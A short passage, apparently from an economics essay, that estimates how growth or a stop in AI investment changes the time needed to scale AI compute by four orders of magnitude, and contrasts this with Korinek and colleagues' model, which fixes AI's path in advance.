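Doubling the growth factor shortens the time needed to cover the four orders of magnitude by less than a year, while ending the growth lengthens it by more than two. If investment grows 2.5-fold a year for two more years and then stops growing, the four orders take 4.9 years. Each further year of growth before the stop shortens the time by about 0.6 years, by the same rule that gave the effect of moving the trigger.

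The delay would be much longer if the speed of running experiments limited algorithmic progress, so that it slowed in proportion to compute. In that case, if investment stopped growing, the four orders of magnitude would take about 12 years.

Korinek and colleagues go further and fix the path of AI. Each of their scenarios sets in advance how many tasks AI affects and how widely firms use it. Investment still responds to profits, and a 10% rise in the return on capital leads to about 33% more capital. But neither the extra capital nor faster research makes AI more capable. Their model can estimate what a given amount of automation would do to wages and growth, but it can't show how spending changes AI's arrival date.
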